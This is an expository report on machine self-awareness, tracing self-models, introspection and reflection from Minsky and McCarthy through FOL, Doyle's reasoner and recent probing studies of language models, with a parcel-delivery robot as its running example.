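# Machine self-awareness: what a program needs in order to reason about itself

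## What self-awareness means for a program

Machine self-awareness is a computer program's ability to represent facts about itself and reason with them. These facts may concern its present state, history, abilities or inner workings, and the program's representation of them is called a self-model. Researchers in artificial intelligence have argued since the 1960s about which abilities a program needs to count as self-aware. Some have built programs with a few of those abilities, at first in formal logic, later in robots, and most recently with large language models, the neural networks that produce text in today's chatbots.

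The example throughout is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. It has a camera, a map, a battery and a list of jobs. One of the doors on its route is sometimes locked. Most of the robot's information is about the building, but some is about the robot itself, such as that its battery is at 40 percent, that it has not visited the third floor today, and that it cannot climb stairs.

Most researchers in this field want useful behaviour, so they set aside the question of whether a robot feels anything. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) thought that robots could match any human behaviour without qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), he therefore proposed to study the facts about itself that a program benefits from knowing.

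### How a program can hold a belief

There are three common accounts of what it means for a robot to believe that a door is locked, and they sometimes differ on which beliefs a machine has.

On one account a belief is a stored sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this with a robot whose memory contains, in machine language, a sentence meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks what water consists of, the robot fetches the sentence and works out a reply. Storage alone is not enough, since the sentence must also be available for inference and planning. (A robot with the text of a novel on its disk does not believe the novel.)

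In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) sketched a program whose knowledge consists entirely of sentences in mathematical logic. One region of memory, which McCarthy called the program's consciousness, holds the sentences in current use. The program can reason only with sentences in this region, and it puts its conclusions there too. Newer sentences crowd older ones out into main memory. The program adds sentences by observing its surroundings and its own memory. It needs no new machinery for beliefs about its beliefs, because "the door is locked" and "I believe that the door is locked" are both sentences, and the same rules of inference apply to both.

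A belief can also be a state that an observer describes as a belief. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, used a thermostat as the simplest example. It has three possible beliefs ("the room is too cold", "the room is too hot", "the room is OK") and one goal, for the room to be OK. The observer supplies these sentences, since the thermostat contains none, and matches them to its states with a rule B(s, p), read as "when the machine is in state s, it believes p".

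An observer could make up any rule for ascribing beliefs to a machine, so McCarthy set conditions on a good one. The beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, change sensibly as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two rules account for the behaviour equally well, the observer should choose the one that ascribes fewer beliefs, which means ascribing none to a stone. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that the example was partly a provocation. The approach helps with complicated machines. When a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, a technician can ask whether the system believes that the user's quota has run out, and can often find the fault without reading much of the code.

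A belief produces no behaviour by itself, which may be a problem for this approach. In the encyclopedia's example, a person who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. McCarthy's conditions allow for this, at least in part, because they apply to a set of beliefs and goals as a whole.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether an observer can usefully describe language models as having beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with results to forecast. For each case, they wrote 16 requests that all depended on the same unknown fact. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single degree of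 belief for each case, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. This is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful description of the stronger models, at least for yes-or-no unknowns, the only kind tested. The experiment did not establish what inside the model corresponds to the inferred number.

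The third account treats a belief as a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Such a network consists of many simple units joined by adjustable connections, or weights, and need not contain anything like a list of sentences. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places currently active beliefs in the network's activations, the numbers that flow through it as it runs, and standing beliefs in its weights. Chalmers points out that finding an active concept is not enough to find a belief, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

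To find active beliefs, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact off the activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, did this with a language model that had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a maze drawn in text. Just before the model began to reason in words, the probes could tell with 100 percent accuracy whether the door was open and whether the model held the key. After the reasoning they were right about 89 percent of the time. (The perfect score for the key is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt told the model whether it had the key.)

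Information that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model does. The model's actions can also contradict its answers to direct questions. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and then walked into the wall. By the standard in the encyclopedia's robot example, information that never reaches inference or planning would not count as a belief.

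A program that stores its knowledge as sentences can search its memory for "the door is locked." A neural network has no such list of sentences, so when a language model describes its own internal state, someone has to check whether the description came from that state or merely sounds like what a person would say.

### Object level and meta level

McCarthy's thermostat can believe that the room is too hot, but it has no beliefs about its beliefs. The usual distinction is between the object level, which is reasoning about the world, and the meta level, which is reasoning about that reasoning.

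Psychologists use the same pair of terms for people. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri give the example of planning a birthday party. (DARPA is the US Defense Department's research agency, and the workshop took place in April 2004.) Choosing the guests and the cake is object-level thinking. Judging whether the plan is complete, or deciding to drop it and try another approach, is meta-level thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) summarizes the standard psychological model, which Nelson and Narens published in 1990. Monitoring carries information from the object level up to the meta level, and control carries decisions back down. Only the meta level keeps a model of the other level.

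In AI, the terms "object level" and "meta level" come from automated reasoning, the branch that builds theorem-proving programs. *Evaluating the Meta- and Object-Level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) traces them to work by Bundy in 1983, in which the object level is a theory and the meta level is reasoning about how the program represents that theory. For the delivery robot, "parcels for the third floor go by the lift" is an object-level statement, while "my lift rule has not helped with any route this week, so I should try it last" is a meta-level one.

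A program can use a rule without having any beliefs about it. McCarthy noted that many programs of the 1970s applied modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p", but could not reason about their own ability to draw conclusions with it.

Work on language models sometimes uses the terms more loosely, with "meta-level" meaning high-level planning and "object-level" meaning carrying out the steps. A plan to visit six rooms in a certain order is meta-level in this looser sense. It is object-level in the older sense, which is the one that matters for self-awareness, because the plan is about rooms, not the program's own reasoning.

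### Monitoring, explaining and knowing oneself

Many ordinary machines keep track of themselves in some way, so Amir and colleagues distinguished explicit self-awareness from two weaker notions, self-monitoring and self-explanation.

Self-monitoring means that a system watches and evaluates its own processes and steps in when needed. For example, a phone may dim its screen when the battery runs low. Self-monitoring doesn't require general reasoning. According to the workshop report, operating systems and insects may monitor themselves without it.

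Self-explanation is a system's ability to recount and justify what it did. A navigation app that displays "new route, accident on the bridge" does this in a small way, and it needs hardly any model of itself to do so. *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) cites a more elaborate example, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved toy blocks around a simulated table and could answer questions about why it had moved one. Schubert judged that SHRDLU did not really understand its own explanations.

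Explicit self-awareness requires a full self-model, in a form that the system can use in its general reasoning and can communicate. Few, if any, household gadgets meet this requirement. A human courier meets it when they say, "I always get lost in the east wing, so give me a map or send Ana". The courier has combined a fact about themselves with facts about the building and a colleague, drawn a conclusion, and told somebody.

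Schubert describes how a robot might do something similar when its owner comes home and asks whether anyone phoned. The robot reasons from what it knows about itself. It hears the phone ring whenever it is switched on and nearby, and it remembers calls for days. It was on and nearby all afternoon and remembers no call, so it concludes that nobody phoned. If one of these premises turns out to be false, the robot can at least find out which. A program that only searched its memory for a call would also answer no, even if it had spent the afternoon out of earshot.

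Some forms of machine self-awareness are simple. An operating system, for example, can compute a checksum from the contents of its own memory every few minutes to detect corruption. In 1979, McCarthy called this a simple form of introspection, but complained that programs of the time did little introspection of any interest. In *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, McCarthy (2004) listed battery state and remaining memory under "easy self-awareness". Amir and colleagues also treat these as simple forms that many systems already have.

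A robot's battery reading is information about the robot, but it counts for little as self-awareness because the program typically doesn't treat it as a fact about the robot. The reading only triggers one fixed response, such as driving to the charger when the charge drops below 20 percent. If the same input came from an outdoor thermometer, the program would run exactly as before, and the robot would go and charge itself in cold weather.

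In his 2004 notes, McCarthy doubted that self-observation needs any special mechanism, and compared awareness of being hot with awareness that the room is hot. If he is right, a reading's contribution to self-awareness depends on how much of the program's reasoning can use it, not just on whether it is about the machine. For example, McCarthy expressed in logic a machine's knowledge that it will be aware of a low battery, and also its knowledge that it might not be, perhaps because a sensor has broken. A robot that knew it might not notice a low battery could decide to recharge early or ask someone to inspect it.

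A system can be adaptive and robust without explicit self-awareness, as the workshop report acknowledges, and Schubert gives the spider as an example. The case for giving a program a self-model therefore depends on what the model lets the program do.

### Three abilities to look for

This report uses three abilities to compare cases from the 1960s to the present. They are not an established classification. McCarthy's 2004 notes contain something close to each of them, scattered among many other examples.

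**Predicting one's own future beliefs.** At nine in the morning, a delivery robot does not know whether a door is locked, but it concludes that it will know by noon. It can conclude this because it knows that its round passes the door at eleven, that its sensors can tell whether a door is locked, and that it will still remember the result at noon. It can therefore accept the afternoon's parcels now and choose the route later. If it could predict only the state of the door, it would have to guess now, or plan for both possibilities without knowing when it could stop.

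A program can reason, without acting, about what it would perceive. Suppose a robot at a junction concludes, "If I turned left I would see the stairs." That view of the stairs is a counterfactual percept, meaning what a system would sense if the world or its own action were different. To reach this conclusion, the robot needs both a map that puts the stairs to the left and some model of its camera's height, direction and range. If the camera has slipped and points at the ceiling, the robot would not see the stairs by turning left, even though the map is correct. The robot can also use the conclusion to test its own position. If it turns left and sees a blank wall, then it is lost, the map is out of date, or the camera has a fault.

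**Detecting flaws in one's own reasoning.** After an hour without a delivery, the robot concludes, "I keep trying the same failed plan." To do this, it needs a record of its attempts and a way to recognize that two of them are the same in the respect that matters. A counter that gives up after five tries would be simple self-monitoring, and it would not detect that the routes by the lift, the loading bay and the back corridor all lead through the same locked door. McCarthy wanted a theorem prover called SNARK to observe that it was slow because it kept "proving equivalent lemmas over and over". Each of those lemmas (the intermediate results of a proof) could be correct, so the program would have to examine the whole run of its work to find the flaw, not just check for false statements.

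## Minsky and McCarthy: the first requirements, 1965 to 1979

The idea that a thinking machine needs a model of itself goes back at least to Marvin Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965). Minsky, who had started the artificial intelligence group at MIT with McCarthy, had been revising the paper since about 1954 and published it when more revision seemed pointless. He mainly wanted to explain why people get confused about mind and body. To do that, he had to work out what a person or machine needs in order to answer questions about itself.

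### A model that includes its owner

If a creature can answer a question about an experiment without performing it, it knows something about the world. To do this, it needs something inside it that stands in for the world, which Minsky called a model. By his definition, an object A* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B.

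The definition depends on the observer. A floor plan is a good model of an office building for a delivery robot that needs to know which corridors connect, but a poor one for a firefighter who needs to know which walls will burn. Minsky thought that definitions which leave out the observer are circular or rely on vague talk of "essential features".

In Minsky's notation, an asterisk means "model of". A person M answers questions about the world using an internal model, W*. Because the person is part of the world, W* includes M*, a model of the person. The person uses M* to answer ordinary questions about themselves, such as how tall they are. M* contains no ready answer to a very broad question, such as what kind of thing the person is. To answer that, the person has to describe M* as a whole, which requires a model of M*, written M**. A delivery robot's M* might contain its width and battery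 level, while its M** might record that M* contains a lot about the robot's wheels and almost nothing about how it chooses routes.

Minsky admitted that he could not say how to tell which questions need the higher model. He was also unsure whether the higher model is part of the lower one, W*, or the other way round. The higher model must be able to run W* as a subroutine, so in that sense it contains W*. But W* contains everything the person knows about, including the higher model. He concluded that "contained in" is too simple a notion to describe how the parts of a program are related.

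### Why people say they have a mind and a body

According to Minsky, a person's model of the world divides roughly into two parts, one for mechanical and geometric matters and the other for goals, meanings and social life. Someone who finds a parcel on their desk would use the first part to work out what is holding it up, and the second to work out who left it there and why. People's models of themselves are divided the same way, with one part about a physical body and the other about a person with plans and friends.

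Minsky used this division to explain why people believe in dualism, the view that mind and body are different things. When people are asked what kind of thing they are, they describe their self-model. Because it has two parts, they say they have a mind and a body. If they are then asked how the two are connected, they give muddled answers, because the boundary between the parts is blurred and the many links across it are hard to describe. Their first answer may be a fair description of the self-model, but it is not evidence that a person consists of two kinds of thing.

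Minsky expected people to go on using a two-part model of themselves despite scientific progress. Quantum theory underlies chemistry, but chemistry remains a separate subject because quantum theory is too remote from everyday chemical problems. A complete theory of the brain would be similarly remote from the question of why a colleague is annoyed.

This is a plausible explanation, but Minsky offered only everyday observations in support of it. People might instead talk about minds and bodies because their language or religion taught them to. To separate these explanations, one could build machines with differently divided self-models, keep them away from human talk about minds, and ask them what kind of thing they are. (Today's chatbots would be poor subjects, because the text they learned from is full of dualism.)

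Minsky gave a similar account of free will. People can see rules at work in some parts of their own minds but not in others. They could attribute the rest to chance, but they dislike the idea of being controlled by chance as much as by rules. So they add a third part to the self-model, a "will", which contains no information. Whenever they notice a regularity in it, they move that regularity to the part that follows rules.

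Minsky predicted that intelligent machines would be as confused and stubborn as people about questions such as consciousness. The strength of a machine's opinion about its own consciousness would show only what its self-model is like. A program that is asked about itself may answer from a self-model that is wrong.

Minsky also had a practical reason for giving a machine a self-model. He thought advanced problem solving requires planning, which means breaking a problem into parts and deciding how much effort to spend on each. A machine that does this has to represent its own goals and resources.

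### McCarthy on introspection

McCarthy also started from what a program needs to know. In the 1979 paper that contains the thermostat example, he defined introspection as a machine's forming beliefs about its own mental state. A program does this in a simple way when it checks whether it has a piece of information and asks for it if it doesn't. For example, a delivery robot might find that it has no room number for a parcel and ask at reception.

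The definition does not specify how the beliefs must arise. If a robot learned from its instruction manual that it forgets jobs after a week, it would count as introspecting, even though anyone could have read the same manual. A stricter definition would also require the belief to come from the state it is about.

The heating system in McCarthy's house lacked beliefs of this kind. It was too hot upstairs because a stuck valve prevented the system from shutting off the hot water. The system could not represent the fact that its action had failed, so it could neither report the failure nor work around it. The family worked around it by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled down, then letting both floors warm up together, which the system was physically able to do itself. McCarthy wanted a system that would know whether its attempted actions had succeeded, and he thought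 it might be worth building because plumbers were getting more expensive and microcomputers cheaper.

McCarthy argued that introspection is in principle easier for programs than for people, because a program can inspect all the memory that holds its instructions and data, while people have no comparable access to their own brains. A program with enough free storage can even calculate how it would react to a particular input.

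He was right about access, but a program also has to interpret what it finds, which is much harder with a neural network's weights than with stored sentences.

### Four levels of self-consciousness

McCarthy expected there to be many kinds of self-awareness, and he described four levels of what he called self-consciousness. He treated awareness as belief in certain sentences, so the levels concern what a machine can represent about itself, not what it feels. The examples below use the delivery robot.

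1. **Observing and controlling its own body.** The machine can almost always observe or control certain quantities, such as the positions of its joints. A robot with an arm can tell the angle of its elbow and change it. McCarthy was inclined to call this the most primitive form of self-consciousness, but had no strong argument against anyone who wanted to require more.
2. **Having a term for itself.** The machine's internal language includes a term "I" for an object that persists over time and has a location, as other objects do. The robot can then apply general facts about objects to itself: "Anything wider than 70 centimetres gets stuck in the archive doorway. I am 75 centimetres wide, so I would get stuck." McCarthy did not insist on a single body, because a distributed computer might have sensors and motors in many places.
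3. **Regarding itself as one actor among others.** Much the same conditions allow the machine and other actors to do things. The robot can reason, "Couriers need a badge to enter the laboratory, so I need one too."
4. **Applying "believes", "wants" and "can" to itself.** The machine must also have beliefs about past situations and be able to imagine future ones. The robot can think, "Yesterday I believed that the door was open, and I was wrong. If it is locked tomorrow, I can ask Ana for the key."

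A machine at the fourth level has most of what it needs to predict its own future beliefs, since it can imagine a future situation and reason about what it would believe in it. None of the levels requires a machine to find mistakes in its own reasoning.

In a 1983 draft for general readers, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy gave a shorter list of what human self-consciousness involves. It included wants about one's own mind, such as a smoker's wish not to want a cigarette. He thought some items were easy to program, and described many programs as "partially self-conscious".

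### The program that defies its own prediction

McCarthy noticed a paradox in the idea that a program could find out what it is about to do by calculating how it would react to an input. If the program could predict its own action in less time than the action takes, it could refuse to do what it had predicted.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction and has ten seconds to turn left or right. It contains a routine that, given a complete description of any robot and its situation, always correctly predicts within two seconds which way that robot will turn. The robot's programmer adds an instruction to run the routine on the robot itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. The description given to the routine includes this new instruction.

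If the routine predicts "left", the robot turns right, and if it predicts "right", the robot turns left, so the prediction is wrong either way. Therefore, no routine can be both always correct and always that fast.

A real prediction routine would probably finish too late. Suppose it simulates the robot step by step, taking at least one real second for each simulated second. The robot waits for the prediction and turns left if none arrives within ten seconds. The routine therefore has to simulate a robot that is itself waiting for a prediction. After ten simulated seconds, the simulated robot still has no prediction, so it turns left. The routine now has the correct answer, but at least ten real seconds have passed and the real robot has already turned left.

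McCarthy concluded only that self-simulation must be slow, which he said was not surprising. The physicist Seth Lloyd later proved a more precise version, which *Free agency and determinism* (2021) summarizes. No program can predict all the decisions of programs that have unlimited time to decide. If the programs must decide within a time limit, a single program can predict all their decisions, but some predictions take longer than the limit.

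### Robots in the Game of Life

The robot at the junction might fail to predict itself only because it knows too little about the world. To rule out this explanation, McCarthy imagined robots that know all the physics of their world and exactly how that world began.

They live in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Its world is a grid of cells, each on or off, that all change together in steps. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off. Under these rules, some patterns of cells can work as general-purpose computers and copy themselves. McCarthy imagined such patterns programmed to study their world, talk to each other, cooperate and compete.

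Each robot could carry a record of the starting state of the grid, including the record itself. McCarthy avoided an endless series of descriptions of descriptions by letting the robot read the same strip of cells both as a description of the world and as a description of the strip.

A robot with this record could simulate as much of its world's history as it liked, provided it could grow into empty space for more memory. But the simulation would run more slowly than the world, so it would never reach the present, let alone the future. No mathematical shortcut could work for every pattern, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy compared the proof to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Physical unknowables* extends this kind of result to any deterministic system that can support a general-purpose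 computer. Some patterns are still easy to predict, such as one that never changes or a single glider, which is a small pattern that moves steadily across the grid.

A Life robot that had to deal with other robots would therefore need more than simulation. McCarthy claimed, though he did not know how to prove it, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and goals to the others, and assume that they would do what they believed would achieve their goals. Its designer could build in this psychology, or the robot could learn it from experience. But the robot could not work it out from the rules of Life alone, because the rules allow infinitely many kinds of robot.

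### What the argument leaves possible

The argument rules out a general method that predicts every program correctly and always finishes before the program does, if both run at the same speed. A program can make useful predictions about itself with a much weaker method.

A robot that always drives to its charger when its battery falls to 20 percent can predict hours in advance that it will do so, as long as nobody has programmed it to defy its predictions. A robot can also predict its decisions with a method that is usually right but sometimes fails. Lloyd, in *A Turing test for free will* (2013), suggested that the limits on predicting one's own decisions might not matter much in practice, partly because programs that run for a very long time are rare.

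A prediction can also leave out most of the details. The robot may know that it will be on the third floor at noon without knowing every turn it will take to get there. It can also conclude, without simulating itself, that it will know by noon whether a door is locked.

The argument also does not prevent a program from studying itself when there is no deadline. Minsky had already pointed out that a machine can contain a complete description of itself and use it to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. It can also examine a recording of an earlier state in full detail, but it cannot analyse every step as it happens, because it would never get past the first one.

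Another computer can predict the robot too. Aaronson noted in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that, as far as this argument goes, one agent needs only slightly more computing power than another to predict it. But the faster computer must not tell a contrary robot the answer in advance. If it announces "left", the robot will turn right, no matter how quickly the computer worked. The computer could instead put its prediction in a sealed envelope for the robot to open afterwards.

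A program cannot always look up its decision in advance, so it may have to decide by comparing its options. McCarthy thought programmers would have to give such a program much the same attitude to its own choices as people have to theirs. He called a machine's action X free if the machine would not have done X had it believed "I shouldn't do X now" instead of "I should do X now". Minsky had treated the will as an empty part of the self-model, but McCarthy's definition makes the idea of free choice useful in designing programs.

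### The dispute over thermostats

McCarthy's definition of introspection assumes that machines can have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle rejected this assumption, at least for the machines McCarthy had in mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs by asking readers to think hard about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious.

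Searle openly asserted his main point without arguing for it. He held that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, that the study of the mind starts from such facts, and that a theory that denies them is therefore false. He did argue that AI researchers should worry, because if thermostats have beliefs then minds are everywhere, and a theory of this kind cannot explain how minds differ from thermostats or livers. He also held that the difference must lie in the systems themselves, because if it depended on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He thought people say that a thermostat "perceives" the temperature only as a metaphor, because they made the device for their own purposes.

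In his reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that his view implied that all machines have beliefs. He would not ascribe them to telephones, light switches or calculators. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only when that was the best way to express what someone knows about it, and when the beliefs met conditions like those he had set out in 1979. For instance, a child who understands what it is to fool a person can use the explanation that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with no members or one member, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the system worse.

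This answers the worry that minds would be everywhere, since McCarthy's conditions exclude most objects, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about observers because it still refers to what someone knows about the system. McCarthy gave a better answer in the 1979 paper, where he compared finding a machine's beliefs to solving a cryptogram, a message in a secret code. A solver can rarely prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. Similarly, a complicated machine is unlikely to have two very different sets of beliefs that explain its behaviour equally well. A thermostat, though, is like a very short message, and McCarthy was unsure whether to give it a single belief that the room is too cold or separate beliefs about what the temperature is and what it should be.

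He later changed his wording, if not his position. In *Themes from John Searle* (1987), he wrote of "weak mental qualities", internal states that relate to behaviour in some of the ways human beliefs and goals do. He added that the distinction between weak and genuine mental qualities was not clear to him.

If Searle is right, no thermostat has beliefs, and a program does not gain beliefs just by running the right instructions, so it cannot introspect in McCarthy's sense. An engineer can still test whether a robot detects that it lacks a room number and whether it asks for one.

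### McCarthy's verdict in 1979

McCarthy wrote that the machines people had found useful so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs, although programs would need them to reason about what they did not know and where to find it out. Even chess programs had beliefs almost entirely about particular positions, and he blamed many of their weaknesses on their having almost no general beliefs about chess. He saw no obstacle in principle to a program that introspects, but programmers did not yet know how to make a program "look at itself in a useful way".

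## Programs that read and change their own workings: FOL, Doyle's reasoner and 3-Lisp

Around the time of McCarthy's complaint, three researchers were trying to make programs that could usefully examine themselves. Richard Weyhrauch, at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, had a program called FOL that could reason about its own proofs. At MIT, Jon Doyle designed a program that would choose what to reason about next, and Brian Cantwell Smith devised 3-Lisp, a programming language whose programs can inspect and alter themselves while they run.

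### A program that contains its own description

McCarthy's imagined Life robots avoided an endless series of self-descriptions by reading one strip of cells in two ways. The logician Stephen Kleene had shown in 1938 that programs in general can use a similar trick, which programmers now often demonstrate with a program that prints itself. This one is in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
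print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The template is a copy of the program with a gap, written `%r`, where the template itself should be. (In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines, character for character. There is no regress because the template does not contain itself. The program uses it twice, once as the text with the gap and once as the text that fills the gap.

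A program can do other things with its own text besides print it. If the programmer replaces `print(s % s)` with `print(len(s % s))`, and makes the same change in the template, the program prints 50, its own length in characters. Kleene's recursion theorem covers every such case. For any computable function f of two inputs, there is a program p that outputs f(p, x) on every input x. A programmer can therefore always write a program that performs a chosen computation on its own text.

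In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates the theorem with a transparent-fronted robot that stands before a mirror and a board. The robot reads its own mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, where the robot can work on the copy. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot does not need to contain it.

However, a program's text stays the same throughout a run. A delivery robot that has just failed to open a door for the fortieth time has the same program text it had that morning. Changing the copy on the board would not change the robot's behaviour either. For computational reflection, a running program must have access to a description of itself, and changing that description must change the program.

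### FOL: a theory about a theory

Weyhrauch began FOL in 1972 and had all its main parts working together by June 1977. He described it as a machine for conversations about reasoning. The user tells FOL which words and symbols to use, then which facts to accept, and works out the consequences with it. Weyhrauch (1978) explains in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* that a theory in FOL has three parts: a language, a set of facts, and computer procedures for some of the things the language describes. For example, a theory of arithmetic may contain the symbol "+" together with a procedure that adds.

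FOL also has a theory about theories, called META. Its objects are formulas, proofs and theorems, whereas those of arithmetic are numbers. Rules that Weyhrauch called reflection principles carry results between the two theories. If FOL has proved a formula in arithmetic without assumptions, it can assert in META that the formula is a theorem. It can also assert a formula in arithmetic once it has established in META that the formula is a theorem.

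One of Weyhrauch's examples is to find n when n + 2 = 7. Within arithmetic, the proof goes like this:

1. n + 2 = 7. (assumption)
2. If n + 2 = 7, then (n + 2) − 2 = 7 − 2. (subtracting 2 from both sides)
3. If n + 2 = 7, then n = 5. (simplifying)
4. n = 5. (from lines 1 and 3)

To avoid repeating this for every equation, Weyhrauch added three statements to META. The first defines a simple equation as one with a variable plus or minus a numeral on the left and a numeral on the right. If the left side is a sum, the number on the right must be larger than the one on the left, because this arithmetic has no negative numbers. (The condition also excludes n + 2 = 2, whose solution is 0, but the only harm is that FOL leaves it unsolved.) The second defines the solution, which is calculated by subtracting if the left side is a sum and adding if it is a difference. The third, which Weyhrauch named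 SOLVE, states that the variable equals the calculated number.

After line 1, the user can type `REFLECT SOLVE 1`, and FOL replies that n = 5. To do this, FOL switches to META, looks up SOLVE and finds that it applies to a fact. It fetches line 1 from arithmetic and gives it a name in META. It then checks that the line has the right form, subtracts 2 from 7, builds the formula "n = 5", and adds the formula to arithmetic with a note that it depends on line 1. This replaces a proof in arithmetic with a calculation in META. FOL does not have to search for a proof in META, because its code already contains procedures for taking formulas apart and putting them together.

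One command has replaced three steps, but the user had to write three statements first, which is hardly worthwhile unless there are many equations to solve. The saving can be much larger for other problems. For example, a formula made up only of letters joined by "if and only if" is always true if each letter occurs an even number of times. Checking such a formula with ten different letters by truth table would take 1,024 rows, but with this fact in META, FOL only has to count how often each letter occurs.

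The shortcut is only as good as the statements in META. FOL did not prove that SOLVE was correct, because Weyhrauch had simply told it so. If he had written "add" where he meant "subtract", FOL would have concluded that n = 9. Weyhrauch thought "the teacher told me" was a reasonable justification for a start, and suggested that a user could also tell FOL how to produce the full proof on request. (A system that extends this kind of trust to all its own proofs relies on the soundness schema, "if I can prove p, then p is true", which has limits of its own.)

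A third level can hold advice about using the second. Weyhrauch sketched a rule that chooses between two methods of proof based on the form of a definition. This was the only example in his memo that he had not yet run.

META is also a theory, so Weyhrauch gave META a name for itself and let FOL apply META to itself. META includes a statement, ANDI, that any two theorems joined by "and" make a theorem. The command `REFLECT ANDI ANDI ANDI` applied this statement to two copies of itself, and FOL produced the theorem "ANDI and ANDI".

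The result is useless, but the experiment worked and led Weyhrauch to a difficulty. If a user asks META twice for the number of the latest step in its own proof, the two answers differ, because giving the first answer adds a step. In ordinary logic, drawing a conclusion never changes what the conclusion is about. Weyhrauch thought that systems like META would need a new idea of what makes a rule of inference valid, and he admitted that the existing FOL code could not properly handle such a system.

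### Doyle: reasoning as a kind of action

A program with thousands of facts can draw far more conclusions than it needs, and it can rarely tell from the facts which conclusions are worth drawing. In *Reflexive Interpreters*, Doyle (1978) called this the problem of control. He connected it with the "advice taker", McCarthy's 1958 idea for a program that people could improve just by telling it things.

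In his doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) proposed that a program should treat reasoning as a kind of action. For example, a delivery robot has to decide whether to visit the third floor or the fourth, and whether to work out a new route or search its memory for an old one. On Doyle's approach, it makes both decisions in the same way.

Doyle called his program SEAN. It was to describe its concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions and skills in a single language, a variant of standard logic. The language includes a name for the program as a whole, so SEAN could check whether a possible new belief is consistent with everything it already believes. It would run in a cycle, examining its current state and then acting, for example by moving something or drawing a conclusion.

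Each belief, desire or intention comes with its reasons. Doyle used "reason" to mean a record of the step by which the program reached the belief, not the earlier belief it started from. SEAN holds a belief only while at least one of its reasons is valid. Suppose the delivery robot believes that the lift is working because it read a notice, and then learns that the notice is a year old. The robot can add a reason that defeats the old one. If it has no other valid reason for the belief, it drops it.

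Decisions work the same way. In Doyle's example, a robot called Robbie is opening a door when he sees a woman coming. He can hold the door or ignore her. Chivalry is a reason to hold it, but Robbie then recalls that modern women find chivalry insulting, which defeats that reason. He next thinks of ordinary politeness between equals. Nothing defeats this reason, so he holds the door.

Robbie weighs its reasons by recording that one overrides another in particular circumstances, and it can later override that judgment too. Sometimes neither reason overrides the other, and the program faces a dilemma. Doyle rejected numerical weights because he thought that many reasons, such as fairness and safety, have no common scale.

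If SEAN found that two of its beliefs conflicted, it was to trace their reasons back to the underlying assumptions and deliberate about which to give up. Doyle planned a similar procedure for faulty skills. Because deliberating about everything would be far too slow, most steps were to run without reflection, as fixed procedures the program had compiled from its earlier plans.

John Batali, then a doctoral student at MIT, started his own work from Doyle's thesis. In *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating A Computational Theory*, Batali (1985) reported that Doyle's theory was never implemented and that Doyle had not shown that SEAN would ever stop deliberating. If reasoning is an action, then deciding what to do is an action too, so the program must first decide how to decide, and before that how to make that decision, and so on. Gilbert Ryle and Hubert Dreyfus had already raised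 this regress as an objection to any theory that bases intelligent action on explicit reasoning.

Batali's answer was that a program must do some things without deciding to. He illustrated how deliberation could then end with a program he was planning, PRAXIS, which would drive a simulated car. Here is his example, adapted to the delivery robot. The robot has two rules for the end of the day:

- **Rule A:** "After five o'clock, return to the charger."
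- **Rule B:** "After five o'clock, if you are carrying medicine, deliver it first."

It also has a general rule to follow the more specific of two conflicting rules, which favours B. But the clinic has closed for the summer, so the robot's owner has added a special rule to follow A if A and B conflict.

At six o'clock, the robot is carrying medicine, so A and B conflict. The general rule favours B and the special rule favours A, so those two rules also conflict. Only the general rule covers this second conflict, and it favours the special rule over itself because the special rule is more specific. The robot therefore follows A and goes to the charger, having deliberated about its own deliberation only once.

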